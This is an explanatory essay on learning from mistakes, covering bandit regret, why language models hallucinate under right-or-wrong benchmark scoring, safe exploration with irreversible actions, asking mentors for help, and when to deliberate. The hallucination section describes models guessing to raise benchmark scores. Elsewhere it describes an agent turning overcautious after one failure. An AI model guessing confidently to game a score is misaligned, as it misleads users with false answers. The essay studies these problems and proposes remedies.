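The standard mathematical model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, explain that the name comes from an imaginary slot machine with several arms, each paying out at its own unknown rate, but they considered medical trials a worthier application. Suppose treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 60%, but the doctor doesn't know either figure and must treat 10,000 patients one after another. The doctor's regret is the expected number of cures lost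 compared with giving everyone B, so each patient who gets A adds 0.1 to it.

A doctor could try each treatment once and then always use the one with the higher observed cure rate. There is a 20% chance (0.5 × 0.4) that A cures its first patient and B does not. B's observed rate is then zero and A's can never fall to zero, so the doctor never tries B again and loses about 1,000 cures.

The doctor can avoid this trap by exploring. In a method called epsilon-greedy, the doctor usually gives the treatment with the better record, but with a small probability ε picks a treatment at random. If ε is 0.1, the doctor will keep giving A to at least 5% of patients, even long after it is clear which treatment is better. That means about 500 patients in 10,000 and 50,000 in a million.

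Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, showed that lowering ε in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of patients so far, makes regret grow only with the logarithm of n. But choosing the right rate requires some idea of how much the treatments differ in effectiveness. In their experiments, well-tuned epsilon-greedy almost always did best, but it got worse quickly when poorly tuned.

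Optimistic exploration needs less tuning. The doctor gives each treatment a score made up of its cure rate so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and always uses the treatment with the higher score. In the version that Auer and colleagues call UCB1, the score is

cure rate so far + √(2 ln n / number of patients given this treatment)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that after 100 patients B has cured 48 out of 80 and A has cured 10 out of 20. B scores 0.60 + 0.34 = 0.94, and A scores 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the next patient gets A. If A turns out to be good, the doctor has gained. If not, A's bonus shrinks with each trial until B overtakes it. The logarithm keeps rising slowly, so the doctor never abandons either treatment for good.

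### How often must the doctor use the worse treatment?

Lai and Robbins proved that no method can avoid this cost altogether. Suppose the doctor stops using A after m patients, because A seems to cure only half of them. A treatment that really cured slightly more than 60% could produce the same record through bad luck. If that has happened, the doctor is now withholding the better treatment from almost everyone who follows. The chance of such a misleading record falls with every patient, at a rate that depends on how different the two cure rates are. For rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the rate is

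0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

and the chance of being misled after m patients is very roughly e^(−0.0204m). A misled doctor could lose cures on nearly all n patients, so the doctor needs to get this chance down to about 1 in n. That takes ln n / 0.0204 patients, or about 49 × ln n.

With 10,000 patients, the natural logarithm is about 9.2, so roughly 450 patients get the worse treatment, and about 45 of them miss a cure that B would have given. With a million patients, the number who get the worse treatment rises only to about 680, so their share falls from 4.5% to less than 0.1%.

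These figures are only illustrative because the theorem is asymptotic. It describes how the number of trials grows as n becomes very large and guarantees nothing about the first 10,000 patients. It also applies only to methods that do well whatever the true cure rates are. A doctor who gave everyone B without evidence would have no regret here, but would have high regret if A were better.

Known methods come close to the limit in the long run. The guarantee for UCB1 is weak in this example, since it allows about 7,400 trials of A in 10,000 patients, but Auer and colleagues describe a more elaborate method whose trials of A grow at close to 50 × ln n. However, Kulkarni and Lugosi (1997) proved that, for any method and any fixed number of rounds, there is some pair of options on which the method does almost as badly as random guessing. This can happen when two treatments are too similar to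 tell apart in the time available, though each wrong choice then does little harm.

Each of the 450 uses of A was a reasonable choice given what the doctor knew, so it would be odd to call them all mistakes in judgement. The doctor needed most of them to learn which treatment was better, and saying "I don't know" would not have avoided them, because nobody else knew either. Learning by acting requires choices that turn out to be worse than the alternative, unless someone has already made them. The theory assumes that the learner can always try again, which is false when a mistake ends learning.

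### Making the mistakes somewhere else

Littlestone noted that mistakes made during training may not matter if the learner stops learning before it starts work. Designers can arrange this in several ways, but each leaves something unlearned.

One way to avoid mistakes during learning is to have the agent copy demonstrations. The file agent could study how an experienced administrator tidies folders, without deleting anything itself. But a careful administrator rarely gets into trouble, so the demonstrations contain few examples of how to recover from it. Suppose the agent copies each step correctly 99% of the time. Over a job of 100 steps, there is a 63% chance that it will depart from the administrator's path at least once, and it may then face a situation it has never seen anyone handle. The administrator could supply the missing examples by watching the agent work and correcting it, but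 then the agent would be making mistakes again, under supervision.

Recorded data can include failures as well as successes, but it contains no results for actions nobody took, and it can mislead an agent about the actions people did take. Suppose staff deleted 5,000 files last year because they knew nobody needed them, and nobody complained. If the record doesn't show how staff knew, the agent might conclude that deleting files is safe. Estimates are also less reliable for actions people rarely took. If a hospital gave treatment B to only 10 of its last 10,000 patients, the estimate of B's cure rate could easily be off by 16 percentage points, which is more than the difference between the treatments.

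In a simulation the agent can make as many mistakes as it needs. The 450 trials of treatment A would then use only computing time. But the agent learns how the simulator behaves, and if the simulator has the two cure rates the wrong way round, more practice will only make the agent surer of the wrong treatment. The agent also can't learn about anything the simulator's builders left out. An agent that practised on simulated disks without Windows junctions would not have learnt that following them into live files is dangerous.

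Agents built on language models can also learn from failures in earlier runs by keeping notes, but in Nakayashiki's experiment, a note about one unlucky run led agents to choose the less reliable tool. A single failure should count for little, as the arithmetic of a bandit problem shows. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that a tool works 50% or 60% of the time. One failure should move the odds only from 1:1 to 1.25:1 in favour of the lower figure. A note that records the failure as a lesson, such as "avoid this tool", gives it much more weight than that.

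### Why language models guess

Language models also learn from failures during training. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those that scored well. What the model learns from a wrong answer depends on how that answer scores compared with "I don't know".

Hallucinations are plausible but false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual scoring encourages models to guess. When the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

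Kalai and colleagues argue that errors start in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Even if every sentence in the text were true, the model would produce some false ones. It can learn spelling from patterns, but no pattern connects people's names to their birthdays. They prove that a model that imitates its text well must make errors at roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as true or false in a test where half are false. It follows that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had made a similar argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for a simpler setting without questions or "I don't know" answers.

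Later stages of training should teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think this has only partly worked because developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, most of which give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while admitting ignorance scores 0, so any guess that might be right raises the expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

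Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 questions out of 100. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, gets three right and scores 73. It ranks higher on the leaderboard despite giving 27 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks should set a confidence target, t, and state it in the instructions for each question. A right answer would still earn one point and "I don't know" would earn nothing, but a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

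p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, a target of 75% means 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and a target of 90% means 9. With a target of 75%, the model that guessed would score 73 − 27 × 3 = −8, and the model that admitted ignorance would still score 70.

Examiners have used such penalties for years, for example in earlier versions of the American SAT, and other researchers had tried them on language models. Kalai and colleagues wanted established benchmarks to include the penalties, because a few special tests for hallucination would have little influence alongside all the others. They also wanted the target stated openly, so that one model could do well at every target by adjusting how readily it answers. If the target is secret, a model that answers readily may be best under one penalty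 and a model that answers less readily under another, and developers can't agree on which to build.

Some evaluators have taken up part of the idea. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that the benchmarks AA-Omniscience and FACTS use scoring that accounts for abstention, but that several projects which reward abstention in training are still judged by right-or-wrong tests. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applied a 4-point penalty for wrong answers, equivalent to a confidence target of 80%, to products that look up documents before answering. It didn't tell the products about the penalty, because the aim was to measure how they behave as sold. The results therefore reflect how much each developer chose to let its product guess, as well as how well the product judges its own knowledge.

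The argument about scoring is sound, but it shows only that a model trying to maximise its score would guess, not how much of the hallucination in real models comes from benchmarks. Some models abstain very well despite the incentive to guess. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked each of 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe and explicitly allowed the answer "NA". The models made up an answer about a third of the time overall, but the rates ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for a small version of Llama 3.2. GPT-5 nano did slightly better than the full GPT-5, so this kind of caution doesn't require a larger model. Newer models have since replaced these, but the spread suggests that developers could reduce guessing considerably while the leaderboards still rewarded it.

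OpenAI, where Kalai works, summarizes the paper in *Why language models hallucinate*. The summary concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. It adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have answers that nobody could find. Like Turing's machine, a model that abstains answers fewer questions.

A penalty also works only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that a model whose stated confidence is accurate does best by answering when that confidence is above the target and abstaining when it is below. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are right half the time will keep answering and lose points.

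Researchers have tried several ways to close this gap. *I-CALM* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and states the rewards and penalties in the prompt. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to abstain based on their confidence. It also applies this idea to individual claims, so a model can give a full answer and highlight the doubtful parts. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with one fixed penalty teaches the model only one level of caution. Its method trains the model to follow whatever confidence target the user sets, and the paper reports competitive calibration with little loss of general ability.

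The learner in Li and colleagues' model receives the right answer whenever it says "I don't know", but a language model that abstains under the new scoring gets zero points and may not find out whether its best guess was right. If it becomes too cautious early on, it could stay that way, much as the file agent did after one unlucky deletion. Trainers can avoid this by making the model guess during training, even when it should abstain in use, or by showing it the answers to the questions it declined.

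Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme treats all wrong answers alike, whereas in practice some do much more damage than others. The same formula can still convert the penalty for a particular mistake into the confidence required to act. The file agent's penalty of 200 corresponds to a target of 200/201, so the agent should delete a file only if it is more than 99.5% sure that nobody needs it. Its engineers would need many cases to check whether that confidence is justified, because an agent that was right 99.5% of the time would make only one mistake in 200 deletions.

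## Which mistakes can a learner not afford?

A doctor comparing two treatments can give A to one patient and B to the next. The first patient may suffer from a wrong choice, but the doctor's later options stay the same. An AI agent that deletes the only copy of a contract can't go back and choose differently, and neither can a drone that flies into a cliff. Most mathematical guarantees about learning by trial and error cover only learners in the doctor's position.

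### Why the usual guarantees assume recovery

The standard model for an agent whose actions change its situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the reward for each action, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A process is communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other by some choice of actions. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) justifies assuming a communicating process on the grounds that the agent can then always recover from a wrong action.

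The diameter of a process measures how hard it can be to recover from a mistake. It is the expected number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another by the best route, for the hardest such pair of states. If the diameter is 20 steps, the agent loses at most about 20 steps' worth of reward per mistake, so it can make many mistakes while it learns. If one action deletes something permanently, the diameter is infinite and this argument no longer holds. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025), for example, still assumes a finite diameter.

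Another approach resets the agent to its starting point after each attempt, as in a computer game or simulator. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that most known methods with guarantees either assume that no mistake is fatal or accept many fatal mistakes during training.

### Two doors

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses an example called "Heaven or Hell" to show what goes wrong without such assumptions. An agent must go through one of two identical doors and can never come back. Behind one door it earns a point on every step, and behind the other it earns nothing.

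There are two possible worlds, one where the left door is good and one where the right door is. Suppose the agent picks the left door with probability p, and the run lasts T steps. Compared with someone who knew the answer, it loses (1 − p) × T points on average in the first world and p × T in the second. These losses add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. Tossing a coin makes both exactly T/2, so no method has a better worst case. Over a million steps, the agent loses at least 500,000 points on average in one of the two worlds, whereas the doctor's regret grew only with the logarithm of the number of patients.

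The agent learns from its first reward which door was good. If it could choose again on every step, it would lose at most one point. But here it learns this too late to use it. Waiting outside might not help either. If the agent earned half a point per step there, it would lose T/2 in both worlds.

Better reasoning can't solve this problem, because the agent has no evidence to reason from. It needs outside information, such as a sign on the door or advice from someone who has seen what is behind it. Real choices usually come with some evidence. A cliff edge looks different from flat ground, and an agent can read in the manual what a delete command does. The example therefore shows only that a learner with no outside information can't be guaranteed to do well, not that every unfamiliar action is equally likely to turn out well or badly.

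### Small risks add up

An agent can also ruin itself through risks that look negligible one at a time. If each step carries an independent 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over 10,000 steps, it falls to about one in 22,000. To keep the total risk over 1,000 steps to 1%, the designers would have to reduce the risk per step to about 0.001%.

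The calculation changes if the risks are not independent. Suppose the only danger is a design flaw that has a 0.1% chance of existing and would cause a disaster on the first step. An agent that survives the first step is then safe, and the risk over 1,000 steps is still 0.1%.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. They consider the probability of avoiding catastrophe at each step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying these probabilities gives the overall probability of avoiding catastrophe, whether or not the risks are independent.

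This is stricter than the usual standard in learning theory, which requires only that the average loss per step shrink towards zero. Suppose one agent has a 1% risk of disaster per step and runs for 100 steps, while another has a 0.1% risk and runs for 10,000. The second agent's risk per step is ten times lower, but its chance of a disaster during the run is more than 99.99%, compared with 63% for the first.

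### Exploring only where there is a way back

People learning a physical skill often make sure they can recover. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a novice with a radio-controlled helicopter, who lifts it barely off the ground and puts it straight back down. They turn this habit into a rule for learning agents. The agent has a home state, and its operators may recall it at an unpredictable time. A policy is safe at level δ if the agent, when recalled, can still get home with probability at least δ.

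The agent needs a return plan it can follow using only what it knows. Suppose only one of two paths leads home, each is equally likely to be the right one, and the other is a dead end. A way home certainly exists, but the agent doesn't know which path it is, so it would get lost half the time. A list of forbidden states or actions is not enough either, because the same action can be part of both a safe plan and an unsafe one.

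Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. They therefore used a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Every policy that meets this condition is safe, but it also rules out some safe policies.

They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring an area of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km, using real elevation data. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and be unable to leave. After 15,000 steps, they measured how much the rover had reduced its uncertainty about the terrain:

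| Required chance of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater and could no longer explore, so in this case a safety rule helped the agent learn. The figures come from one area of simulated terrain, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere.

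The method needs reasonable beliefs about the terrain before the rover sets off, which are a form of outside information. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a related method that explores cautiously outwards from states known to be safe. Being able to return also doesn't guarantee that the rover can undo any damage, since it could crush a scientific instrument and still drive home.

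### Capping the average cost

In a constrained Markov decision process, each action has a reward and a separate safety cost, which measures harm. The agent must maximise its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost below a cap. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as one of the most popular ways to define safety for learning agents.

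A cap on expected harm can still allow a disaster. Suppose the company lets the file agent lose an average of one needed file per night. One policy loses exactly one file every night. Another loses 1,000 files on one night in 1,000 and none on the other nights. Both meet the cap, but the second might put the company out of business. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about a self-driving car that stays in its lane "on average".

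Designers can reduce the problem by counting disasters and setting a very low cap. Wachi and colleagues give the inequality

chance of at least one unsafe step ≤ expected number of unsafe steps

which holds because the number of unsafe steps is at least one whenever there are any. A cap of 0.01 on the expected number therefore keeps the chance of any unsafe step to 1% or less. But it may also rule out acceptable policies. A robot with a 0.5% chance of entering an unsafe area and staying there for ten steps has an expected number of 0.05, so it fails the test even though it is unlikely to enter the area at all. The 1% limit also applies to a single run, and 100 independent runs at that level would bring the chance of trouble back to 63%.

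Sootla and colleagues wanted the limit to hold on every run. Their agent starts with a safety budget, and each safety cost reduces it. The remaining budget is part of the state, so the agent can learn to be more careful as the budget runs down. In theory, exceeding the budget carries an infinite penalty, but they use a large finite one in practice, so the method only approximates the guarantee. Moldovan and Abbeel thought that requiring complete certainty was too strict in most environments, because a sufficiently unlucky series of events can break almost any system.

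A cap on the finished policy also doesn't prevent disasters during training. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that methods for capping expected cost generally don't guarantee that the agent stays under the cap while it learns. Their own method can limit the probability of a collision directly. If the agent starts with a safe policy, it stays within a small margin of the limit throughout training with high probability. They used the method to train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation and then ran them on the real machines, although some of the theory's assumptions didn't hold in practice. Because the method needs a safe starting policy, someone again has to know something about the dangers beforehand.

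### Why thorough explorers meet the traps

Some researchers have tried to design agents that don't need such knowledge. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually does as well as anyone could from its current situation, in every world a computer could simulate. This is a weaker standard than low regret, because it ignores opportunities the agent has already lost. An agent that has gone through the wrong door counts as optimal, since nothing it does there makes any difference.

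Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even this standard is dangerous. Suppose an agent has tried a plan 50 times with poor results and decides never to try it again. In some possible world consistent with everything the agent has seen, the 51st attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. To meet the standard, the agent must do well in that world too, so it has to make the 51st attempt. The same argument applies to the 52nd attempt, and to every other plan the agent could repeat.

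Some of those plans may be able to destroy the agent. An agent that repeatedly follows a plan with a 1% chance of destroying it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and less than a 0.01% chance of surviving 1,000. It will therefore eventually be destroyed unless it loses the ability to follow any such plan. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to become far less capable before it could no longer find any way to destroy itself.

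The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real world brings nearly maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. But Cohen and colleagues say the result holds for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption. These include Inq, which *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced as having a stronger guarantee than any other agent.

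The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, and it doesn't apply to agents that are willing to leave some possibilities untested. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can choose a safe action, which gives 0.5 points per step, or a doubtful one, which gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 point per step afterwards. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the date will never come, and it discounts future rewards by 10% per step. Trying the doubtful action at the start is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never give any points. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops exploring and would never find out if the action started giving points at step 200.

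That seems worth accepting to avoid traps. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would make him fly. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to hand over control. But it has to track probabilities for every computable world, which is impossible in practice.

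In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues avoid this by having the agent judge only how similar the present situation is to earlier ones. They make several assumptions:

- A mentor is available on every step and shows what they would do. The mentor need not be perfect, but the agent will only be about as safe as the mentor.
- Advice carries over between similar situations. If an action was right in one situation, the extra risk of using it in another is at most proportional to the difference between them.
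- The agent can measure how different two situations are.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn. One version of this condition uses Littlestone's limit on the number of mistakes a learner must make.

Without the last condition, an agent that asks the mentor about a shrinking share of its steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own right action. Advice about one region gives no information about the others, so the agent has to guess in every region where it hasn't asked.

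With all four assumptions, the agent can learn safely in the following way:

1. An ordinary learning method proposes an action.
2. The agent looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action.
3. If it finds one, it goes ahead. Otherwise it asks the mentor and follows the advice.
4. The agent also asks at random now and then, so that the learning method keeps improving.

The learning method limits how often the agent differs from the mentor, and the similarity test limits how dangerous each difference can be. Together they ensure that the total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, approaches zero as the planned run gets longer. This holds even though a longer run has more opportunities for disaster, because the agent also requires a closer match before it acts alone. It therefore asks more questions in total, though about a smaller share of its steps.

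The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and follows a separate path, so the agent's shortfall includes all the reward it misses after a wrong choice. The average shortfall per step still approaches zero.

In the 2025 paper, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls slowly, roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps in the run and n is the number of features needed to describe a situation. If we ignore constants, an agent with one feature asks on about 10% of steps in a run of 10,000 and on 1% in a run of 100 million. With ten features, it asks on 66% and 43%, and the share would not reach 10% until the run was 10²² steps long. A file has more than ten features that might matter, so this guarantee alone would not free the company's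 staff from answering questions.

Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, though they suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions the agent asks. They add that recognising unfamiliar situations reliably is still a major open problem. An agent that mistakes a new situation for a familiar one won't ask for help when it most needs it. Their agent also learns only from the mentor's answers, so it can't survive a mistake and become more careful, as a person does after a bad case of food poisoning.

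### The cost of too much caution

An agent can avoid every trap by never doing anything new, but this can also do harm. Suppose treatment B is better than A, but only A has a long record. A doctor who therefore never tries B misses as many cures as the doctor who gave up on B after one failure. Yet no patient dies from an experiment, and nobody can point to a particular decision that was wrong.

Caution also reduced learning in the Mars simulation. The rover that needed a 98% chance of being able to return learned about a fifth as much as the one that needed 70%. Some of that caution was unnecessary, because the method overestimates danger. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's smaller examples, its estimate of the probability of failure was twice the real figure. But the measure of success counted only information and gave no value to the rover itself, and few space agencies would accept a 30%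 chance of losing one.

How cautious an agent should be depends partly on what it would lose by getting stuck. Suppose a detour through an unmapped valley would save the rover one day of work but has a 2% chance of trapping it. With 10 days of the mission left, the expected loss is 0.2 days, so the detour is worth taking. With 1,000 days left, the expected loss is 20 days, and the rover should go around. But knowledge is also worth more early in a mission. If the new route would save a day every month, it would save about 33 days over the rest of the long mission, which would make the detour worthwhile.

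This kind of calculation works when the people who bear the risk also get the benefit and can put a value on the loss. It is much less convincing if the agent risks someone else's life to save its operators a day's work. It also doesn't justify a risk that the agent could easily avoid, for example by archiving a file instead of deleting it.

### Reversibility, size and notice

Whether a learner's mistake is acceptable depends on whether anyone can undo it, how much harm it does and whether anyone would notice it in time.

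*Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on agents built on language models, sorts actions into four classes. Some actions change nothing, such as reading a file. Others have an exact inverse, such as moving a file to another folder. Actions in the third class can only be compensated for. If an agent emails the wrong price to a customer, it can send a correction but can't make the customer forget the first message. Actions in the fourth class, such as publishing someone's medical records, can't even be compensated for. The class depends on the tools as well as the action, so engineers can make an agent safer by giving it a delete command that moves files to a recycle bin.

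Reversibility also depends on who is available to help. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, call a state irreversible if the agent needs outside assistance to recover from it. In their example, a robot arm that has pushed an object off the table can't retrieve it, but a person can put it back in seconds. Xie and colleagues trained agents to recognise and avoid such states, and to ask for help if they got stuck.

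*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) grades actions by the cost of reversing them. It suggests that an agent should refer an action to a person if reversal is impossible, might fail or would exceed an acceptable budget.

The size of a loss matters separately from whether it can be reversed. Permanently deleting a temporary file is trivial, so a rule against all irreversible actions would block a lot of harmless work. Moving every file in the company to the wrong folder is reversible, but it could stop all work for a day.

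Mistakes that nobody notices are hard to learn from, and so are risks that haven't yet led to harm. Plaut and colleagues point out that people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was, except perhaps after an obvious near miss. A clean record can therefore be misleading. An agent with a 0.3% risk of disaster per step has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one.

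Delay can also turn a reversible mistake into an irreversible one. Suppose the company keeps its backups for 30 days, and the file agent deletes a tax record that staff open once a year. Staff could restore the record within those 30 days, but they would not know it was missing. The agent should treat deleting such a file as irreversible, even though the backups work.

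## When should an agent act at once, and when should it stop to think or ask?

An agent can't examine every action as though it might be irreversible. If the file agent spent one minute checking each of its 200,000 files, a night's work would take more than four months. It has to choose which files to check closely, and it can go wrong by checking too little or too much.

### The value of a computation

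Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated each step of a program's thinking as a decision in its own right. They worked on games, where a step might be looking one move further ahead, but the idea applies to anything an agent could work out or look up before acting. A step is worth taking if its value of computation is positive:

value of computation = expected value of the choice after thinking − value of the choice before − cost of thinking

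Suppose action A is certain to be worth 10 points, while action B is equally likely to be worth 20 or −10. B is worth 5 on average, so an agent that has to act now should choose A and get 10. If the agent could first find out what B is worth, it would choose B half the time and get 20, and otherwise choose A and get 10. That averages 15, so the agent should find out first if doing so reduces its score by less than 5 points.

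The inquiry is valuable only because it might change the agent's choice. If B were worth either 8 or −10, the agent would be just as unsure about B, but it would choose A whatever it found out. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) still builds on this framework and works out when the computation that most reduces uncertainty also most improves the decision.

Unreliable information is worth less. If a test of B is right 80% of the time, B is worth 14 on average after a good result, so the agent would switch to B, and the test raises its expected score from 10 to 12. If the test is right only 65% of the time, B is worth 9.5 after a good result, so the agent would choose A anyway and the test is worth nothing.

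An agent acts impulsively if it skips a further thought or check that had a positive value, given what it knew. Suppose the file agent can look up when someone last opened a file, using computing time worth 0.01 points, and this always reveals whether anyone needs the file. If there is a 0.3% chance that somebody needs contract_OLD, looking first avoids an expected loss of 0.003 × 200 = 0.6 points, so deleting the file without looking is impulsive. For a temporary file with a one in 100,000 chance of being needed, looking would save only 0.002 points, which is less than the 0.01 points it uses, so deleting the file without looking is not impulsive, even if somebody turns out to need it.

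Speed alone therefore doesn't make an action impulsive. People tend to make more mistakes when they answer faster, which psychologists call the "speed–accuracy trade-off". Suppose someone gets 80% of questions right at one second each, or 95% at three seconds each. If each right answer adds a point and there is no penalty for wrong ones, answering fast earns 48 points a minute and answering slowly earns 19. If each wrong answer deducts 10 points, answering fast loses 72 points a minute and answering slowly gains 9.

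### Deciding when to stop thinking

Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a paper that dates from around 1990, turns the formula into a procedure:

1. Carry out the computation with the highest expected value after costs, and repeat until none has a positive value.
2. Take the action that now looks best.

Russell tested a program of this kind at the board game Othello. Its opponent used alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks ahead to a fixed depth and skips only the lines of play that can't affect its choice. Both programs scored positions the same way. When the opponent searched six moves deep, Russell's program won six of eight games and examined about 76,000 positions, compared with the opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games is a small sample, and the count of positions doesn't include the time the program spent choosing which ones to examine.

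An agent can't know what a computation will reveal before running it. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, explain that it can estimate the benefit from statistics on how much similar computations helped in the past. Making this estimate also takes time, so Russell and Wefald simplified it by assuming that the agent would act immediately after the next computation. They acknowledged that this assumption does not hold in general.

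Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, point out that an agent using this shortcut tends to stop too early, because changing its choice may take more than one step. For example, a single 65% test can't change the choice, so an agent that looks only one step ahead won't run it. But after two good results from independent tests, B is worth about 13.3 on average, and the option of running both tests is worth nearly 0.9 points before any deduction for running them.

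Hay and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an agent should think. On average, the best possible agent performs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for each computation. Perfect information about B is worth 5 points, so if each test deducts 0.1 points, the agent should run at most 50 tests on average. A particular run can go longer if the results keep conflicting.

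When the doctor who compared two treatments tried the worse one, fewer patients were cured, whereas simulating a bad action usually takes no more computing time than simulating a good one. An agent should therefore be more willing to simulate unpromising actions than to try them. Rules for real trials, such as UCB1, also have no point at which the agent stops experimenting and commits to an action. Hay and colleagues designed rules for simulated trials that did better than UCB1 on simple choices and in Go.

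### Robots that react without planning

Some researchers have argued that robots should deliberate very little. Until the mid-1980s, most work on intelligent agents assumed that an agent would reason from a description of the world to a complete plan. According to Schut and Wooldridge, critics, most famously the roboticist Rodney Brooks, objected that planning can take far too long for an agent that must respond in real time, and that much everyday behaviour seems to come from simple reactions to the surroundings, with no abstract reasoning.

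In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) described robots made of many simple parts that work in parallel, each sensing and acting on the world directly. One part might steer the robot away from nearby objects while another makes it wander. Brooks reported that such robots operated without supervision in ordinary offices.

This can work when the value of computation is low. Suppose a robot needs ten seconds to plan a path along a corridor, and somebody steps into its way every five seconds. The plan will be out of date before the robot can use it. Turning away from the nearest obstacle takes a fraction of a second, and if the robot turns the wrong way, it can turn again. The robot isn't being impulsive, because no amount of planning it had time for would have improved its movement enough to justify the delay.

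But a robot that only reacts depends on its designers having chosen the right reactions beforehand. Schut and Wooldridge discuss a test called Tileworld, in which an agent carries tiles across a grid to fill holes that appear and disappear. In their version, an agent that does no planning moves at random, and if it runs out of fuel, it is stuck for the rest of the run. An agent that plans for too long may arrive after the hole has gone. The best balance between planning and acting depends on how quickly the holes disappear.

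Many researchers responded by combining the two approaches, using fast reactions to handle obstacles and a slower planner to choose where to go. Brooks's position was less extreme than critics suggested. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his later explanation that his robots could have "partial models of the world".

Agents that work only with software have less reason to react quickly. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposed studying agents in operating systems and databases, partly because experiments there are cheaper than with robots. A file usually stays where it is while the agent thinks, so a plan doesn't go out of date as quickly as it would for a robot in a busy corridor. Deleting a file can also be far harder to reverse than a robot's wrong turn.

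### Asking a person

An agent can also pause to ask someone. The same formula applies, with the person's answer as the information, weighed against the delay and the use of the person's time. In the earlier example, the agent asked a mentor in unfamiliar situations and relied on the mentor to know about dangers. A person may also know what people want when the agent doesn't.

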